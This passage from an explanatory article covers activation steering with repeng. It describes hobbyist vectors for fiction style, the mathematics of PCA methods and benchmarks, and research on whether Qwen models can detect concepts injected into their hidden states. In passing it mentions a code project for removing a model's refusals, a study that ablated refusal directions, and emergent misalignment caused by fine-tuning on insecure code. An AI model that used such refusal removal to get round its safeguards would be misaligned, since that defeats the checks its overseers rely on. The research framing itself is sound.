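$$v_{\text{debias}} = \frac{m^{+} + m^{-}}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{ornate}} = \frac{m^{+} - m^{-}}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{simple}} = -\,v_{\text{ornate}}$$

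The de-bias vector moves the model to the midpoint, and the user then adds one of the other two vectors to move it in one direction or the other. Without the de-bias vector, the ornate vector would start from somewhere other than the midpoint.

Combining traits requires lower strengths. For $n$ vectors at equal strength, jukofyork's upper limit ranges from $1/n$, when the vectors all point the same way and their lengths add up, to $\sqrt{1/n}$, when they are at right angles. For four vectors, the range is 0.25 to 0.5.

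### What users reported

The evidence that these vectors improve fiction consists of users' impressions. One participant in the thread wrote that they used to correct the style every time and now only had to correct the story. jukofyork found the vectors easier and more reliable than model merging, in which hobbyists combine the weights of several models into one. They also thought version 2.0 had fixed the default strengths, which had made stories open among corpses. The society trait remained the weakest, even after they rewrote its prompts.

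jukofyork posted a few stories for comparison. Without a vector, Gemma-2-27B wrote about a poor man in a tavern who hears of a monster, feels something other than despair, and learns that sometimes you have to face your demons. With a "dark" vector at strength 1, its narrator is a former surgeon who watches monsters feed and smiles at them. The second story has no uplifting lesson, which is what jukofyork wanted. But that is one story per setting, and a model can write very different stories from the same prompt.

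Nobody in the thread ran a blind comparison, though jukofyork wished for an objective test of creative writing. They said they could recognise broken text, but their reaction to good text was "this looks good but I have no idea why".

They also argued that a control vector keeps working throughout a long story, whereas a model may stop attending to an instruction thousands of tokens back. Vogel had made much the same argument about the car-dealership chatbot. This is the strongest practical reason to prefer a vector for fiction, but neither they nor Vogel measured the effect.

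Academic researchers later tried something similar in *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement* (Vechtomova, French and colleagues, 2026). They made vectors from contrast pairs inspired by the film directors Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B. They report that moderate steering at a single layer gave the prose a more literary register. This makes the hobbyists' impressions more believable, but the researchers didn't test jukofyork's vectors.

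### What other projects took from repeng

Hobbyists were using repeng and llama.cpp together within days of Vogel's pull request. In *Patches for llama.cpp and repeng* (19 March 2024), ChuckMcSneed asked a user who had published control vectors for a large model to upload their modified versions of both programs.

jukofyork's debt to repeng is narrower. The credits in their repository say that the code for saving GGUF files comes from repeng. The code for collecting hidden states comes from a project for removing a model's refusals, and a similar tool inspired much of the original code for analysing directions. So repeng and llama.cpp gave jukofyork a file format and a way to run the vectors, while the method for finding them grew mainly out of other work and jukofyork's own experiments. Two-class PCA comes into it mostly as the "standard" method that jukofyork rejected.

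A later wrapper, *Creative Writing Control Vectors Integration for ExLlamaV2*, loads jukofyork's GGUF files into ExLlamaV2, another program for running compressed models. Its developer calls it a proof of concept and doesn't promise the same behaviour as llama.cpp.

The wrapper did gain a feature that jukofyork had wanted but found too hard to build into llama.cpp. As jukofyork suggested in *Great work!*, it measures the length of the hidden state before adding the vectors and then scales the result back to that length:

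$$h' = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \sum_k s_k v_k \rVert}\,\Big(h + \sum_k s_k v_k\Big)$$

The vectors then change the hidden state's direction without increasing its length, which jukofyork expected to prevent much of the gibberish that appears when several vectors are added together. The developer said it seemed to work fine but hadn't yet compared the two versions.

EasySteer, the vLLM project that borrows code from repeng, serves researchers and companies more than hobbyists. It lets users limit steering to chosen tokens or positions, whereas repeng lets them choose only the layers. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured its speed in tokens per second on a small 1.5B model, steering all 28 layers and generating answers of up to 2,048 tokens. They used all-zero vectors so that every program would write answers of the same length.

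| Program | One request at a time | Many requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 68 | 7,563 |
| EasySteer | 57 | 7,074 |
| repeng | 35 | 317 |

EasySteer was 22.3 times as fast as repeng with many requests at once but only 1.6 times as fast with one request at a time, so most of its advantage comes from the way vLLM handles many requests together. That matters for a large experiment or a public service, but much less for one person writing a story. Vogel considers EasySteer poorly documented and objects that it needs a modified copy of vLLM, which makes it harder to combine with other tools.

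## Single-concept vectors and the introspection experiments on Qwen-32B

Unlike honesty or the traits in jukofyork's set, a concept such as cats or the ocean has no natural opposite, so training a vector for it means contrasting it with something neutral. For these vectors, repeng's default method, pca_diff, can discard the concept it is supposed to find. Vogel used the alternative, pca_center, to study whether a language model can report changes that someone makes to its hidden states.

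### What pca_diff discards

A small example shows what pca_diff loses when it subtracts the average difference. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for something irrelevant, and four contrast pairs gave these differences:

$$(4,1), \quad (4,-1), \quad (4,2), \quad (4,-2)$$

Every pair differs by 4 along the concept. The average difference is (4, 0), and subtracting it from each difference leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Only the irrelevant number still varies, so pca_diff returns the direction (0, 1).

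pca_center keeps the two hidden states of each pair as separate points and measures both from the midpoint between them. A difference $d_i$ becomes the two points $+d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$, so the first pair gives (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). The eight points already average to zero, which leaves PCA nothing to subtract. They spread much further along the first axis than the second, and pca_center returns (1, 0).

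For any set of $N$ differences with average $\bar{d}$ and any direction $w$,

$$\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)^2 = \sum_i \big(w \cdot (d_i - \bar{d})\big)^2 + N\,(w \cdot \bar{d})^2$$

pca_center looks for the direction that makes the left-hand side largest, while pca_diff uses only the first term on the right. The term it ignores is the contribution of $\bar{d}$, which is the difference of means. When the average difference is large compared with the variation between pairs, pca_center gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means.

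Alternating the signs of the differences also prevents this, and the example above then gives (1, 0). Zou and colleagues' method includes this step, but Vogel left it out.

The default still works if the strength of the concept varies enough from pair to pair. With the differences (1, 1), (1, −1), (7, 1) and (7, −1), the average is again (4, 0), but subtracting it leaves values of 3 and −3 along the concept, and pca_diff correctly returns (1, 0). Vogel's honesty prompts may produce this kind of variation, because they cut each fact off at many points and the instruction probably matters more at some points than at others. The results suggest that the variation was large enough for honesty, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it will be. Subtracting the average might also explain why the positive and negative examples in Im and Li's plots didn't separate along the PCA direction.

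bamdad found a case where the default fails completely. They kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and varied the negative prompt over a list of baseline words. With a constant positive hidden state $h^{+}$,

$$d_i - \bar{d} = (h^{+} - h_i^{-}) - (h^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}) = -(h_i^{-} - \bar{h}^{-})$$

The ocean prompt cancels out, and PCA finds the main direction of variation among the baseline words. bamdad checked this by running PCA on the negative hidden states alone. The resulting direction had an absolute cosine similarity of 1.000 with repeng's vector at every layer.

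They also tested the vector's stability by computing it from separate halves of the data. The similarity between halves was about 0.1 to 0.4 with pca_diff and about 0.98 with the difference of means. bamdad recommends the difference of means for this kind of dataset. A similar library, steering-vectors, averages by default.

This failure is easy to miss because repeng still returns a vector of the right shape, and adding it may well change the text. A user who finds that an "ocean" vector has no effect on some behaviour could wrongly conclude that the behaviour is unrelated to oceans.

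### From cats and bread to an introspection test

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether language models can detect a concept added to their hidden states. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so about 20% of the time. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on those models because Anthropic doesn't release their weights.

Vogel tried something similar on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and published the results in December 2025 in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. They made one vector for cats and one for bread. For the cat vector, the positive prompt was "Please talk about cat." and the negative prompt was "Please talk about anything.", each followed by the same set of short reply openings. The code uses pca_center rather than pca_diff. Because the two instructions never change, pca_diff would subtract the average difference between "cat" and "anything" and keep only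 how that difference varies with the openings.

As a first check, Vogel steered the model normally and asked what it was thinking about. With the cat vector at strength 20, the model wrote about "adorable and intelligent creatures known as cats", and with the bread vector it described a soft, chewy loaf.

The introspection test depends on the KV cache. When a language model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, from the token's hidden state. Attention uses them to pass information from that token to later ones. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

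1. The software adds the vector at layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 while the model processes a first message and a fixed reply, which consists only of a pair of brackets. The message says that the researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model.
2. It removes the vector but keeps the KV cache.
3. The model processes a second message, which asks whether it detects an injected thought.
4. The software starts the reply with "The answer is" and records the probability that the next word is "yes" or "no".

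The text is identical with and without the injection, and no steering is active when the model answers, so any difference in the answer must come from the vector's changes to the cache.

At first, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes". Vogel then added a document to the first message that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. They also tried the document with a false statement about where the injection happened, and meaningless Latin filler of the same length. The figures are the probability of "yes" without and with the injection.

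| First message | Cat vector | Bread vector |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.15% → 0.52% | 0.15% → 0.19% |
| Document on introspection | 0.76% → 53.1% | 0.76% → 20.2% |
| Same document, wrong location | 3.3% → 22.3% | – |
| Latin filler | 0.02% → 4.2% | – |

Without the document, a reader would need hundreds of ordinary replies to notice any effect. The filler shows that the document doesn't work merely by giving the vector more tokens to act on.

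### The larger study

Vogel, who also publishes as Theia Pearson-Vogel, then joined the research group Alignment of Complex Systems and expanded the experiment with three colleagues. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. They trained each vector with ten random seeds and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of the run-to-run variation that bamdad found in repeng's PCA.

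With no document, injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the document on introspection, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The lower figure in each case is the false positive rate, or how often the model would say "yes" without injection.

The researchers tested 24 prompts, pairing each of four descriptions of the injection with each of five documents and with no document. They scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50%.

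The best prompt, with 84% accuracy, used the Latin filler and didn't correctly describe the injection. It told the model only that the researcher could do something to make a concept more salient, and asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient now. A prompt that falsely claimed the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights also reached 84% with the document on introspection, while the correct description reached 70%. So high accuracy didn't depend on describing the method correctly, even though giving the wrong location had lowered the cat result in the earlier post.

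Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest two possible explanations but can't tell which is correct. Mentioning the model's internals may trigger a learned habit of denying that it has inner states, or a question about what is prominent now may be easier to answer.

The document's effect also varies between models. The researchers repeated the tests on two larger ones, with three seeds each. The accuracies below are for the accurate description of the injection.

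| Model | Strength | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20 | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama answered "yes" 97% of the time when there was no injection. The document seems to have biased Llama toward "yes", and this could be part of its effect on Qwen too. But bias alone would raise the rate of "yes" answers both with and without an injection, and on Qwen-32B the false positive rate barely changed.

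### Where the signal appears

The researchers also used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. The scores give a rough picture of what the model would answer at that point.

The injection first affects the probability of "yes" around layer 48, well after the last steered layer. The probability approaches 100% near layer 60, then falls sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues interpret this as the final layers suppressing a signal, perhaps because of training that discourages claims about inner states. They didn't test any explanation.

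I think the near-100% figure should be treated with caution. Vogel reports in her post that "yes" also rises in the later layers without an injection, though less, and warns that the logit lens can be misleading. The important result is the gap between the runs with and without injection, and that gap is measured inside the model rather than in the answers it gives.

Some independent evidence supports suppression. Macar and colleagues (2026), whom Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite, studied Google's Gemma3-27B and removed directions associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They found no detection ability in base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in Qwen-32B.

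### Which concept was it?

A model might react to an injection only because something is unusual, without having any information about the concept. The researchers therefore gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and "no injection", and asked for the number of the injected concept. They shuffled the list between trials so that a tendency to write about cats, for example, wouldn't produce the right digit. They read the digits' probabilities with the logit lens, mostly at layer 62, and left out the "no injection" option when scoring.

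The score is mutual information, which measures how much an answer $j$ reveals about the injected concept $i$:

$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Answers unrelated to the injection would score 0 bits, and perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would score $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The accurate description scored 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the document on introspection. The best of the 24 prompts scored 1.66 bits, or 52% of the maximum. It combined a poetic question about whether anything was "echoing" with a text about the history of introspection in human psychology.

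With that prompt, programming was identified 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%. Cats and bread were never identified. The results for the accurate description and the document on introspection show how uneven the scores are:

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
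| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Across all injections, programming and truth make up three quarters of the model's answers, so their high scores are due in large part to the model's preference for those two answers. A preference for programming isn't surprising in a model built for writing code. Love is better evidence that the model can identify an injected concept. Injecting it made that answer eight times as common as it was on average, although the model still chose it less than half the time.

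The failure on cats is surprising because the cat vector had worked so well in the earlier post. It made the model write about cats during ordinary steering, and with the same document it raised "yes" to 53%. So the vector contained the concept, and the model's answers reflected a change, but they gave almost no information about what had changed.

Across the 24 prompts, identification tended to be better under those that produced more "yes" answers under injection (a correlation of 0.68). Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign that detection and identification share a basis in Qwen-32B. The evidence is weak, because a prompt can also produce more "yes" answers by making the model more likely to say "yes" whether or not a concept was injected. Identification was best under a prompt where detection was no better than chance, and neither larger model showed a significant correlation.

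### Noise, bias and other explanations

The simplest objection is that steering adds noise or makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. To test this, the researchers asked unrelated questions after the injection. On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points under the accurate description.

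Those questions are a lenient test, though, because the model is so certain of the answers that even a large change in the odds barely changes the percentages. In Vogel's post, the cat vector raised the probability of "yes" on them from 0.001% to 0.005%, roughly a fivefold increase in the odds. But with the same document, the odds of "yes" on the injection question rose about 150-fold, so a general fivefold bias toward "yes" can't explain the result.

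Answers to less certain questions shifted more. Matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8 points. Questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts, though not the document on introspection, they shifted more than the injection question did. With that document, the injection question shifted by 39.1 points, more than any control question did under the accurate description. The smaller effects with other prompts could partly reflect a general change in how the model answers when it is unsure.

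These harder questions overturned one of the post's findings. Vogel had also used a repeng feature that compares two models' hidden states on the same prompt to make a vector for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task (here, writing insecure code) makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Injecting the vector raised "yes" from 0.8% to 5.3% and hardly affected questions whose answer is always "no", so Vogel concluded that the model could detect it. In the larger study, the vector shifted the injection question by an average of 2.0 points and the opinion questions by 16.6. The researchers no longer interpret the result as detection.

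To test whether noise would have the same effect, they replaced each concept vector with a random direction of the same length. Averaged over 16 prompts, the random vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points and the concept vectors by 21.1, so not every disturbance of that size is enough. But in a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, a random direction probably has little to do with anything the model uses. A meaningful direction might trigger a general response to unusual activity that random noise doesn't.

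Pearson-Vogel and colleagues discuss two critical papers from 2026 that make arguments of this kind. Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is largely independent of the concept, which fits the cat results well. They also argue that identifying the concept shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them as an intervention. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their hidden states from a matching change to their input text, which suggests a general ability to notice anomalies.

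A general response to anomalies can't by itself explain why the model identifies some concepts. Each of the 24 prompts gave at least 0.52 bits of information about the concept. But two separate effects could together explain both results. The model may respond to something unusual, while traces of the concept remain in the cache and influence its choice from the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this possibility. They use "introspection" for a report that depends on the model's internal states and that nobody could produce from the text alone, and they don't claim that the model has a separate process for monitoring itself. They didn't run Singh and colleagues' comparison with changes to the text.
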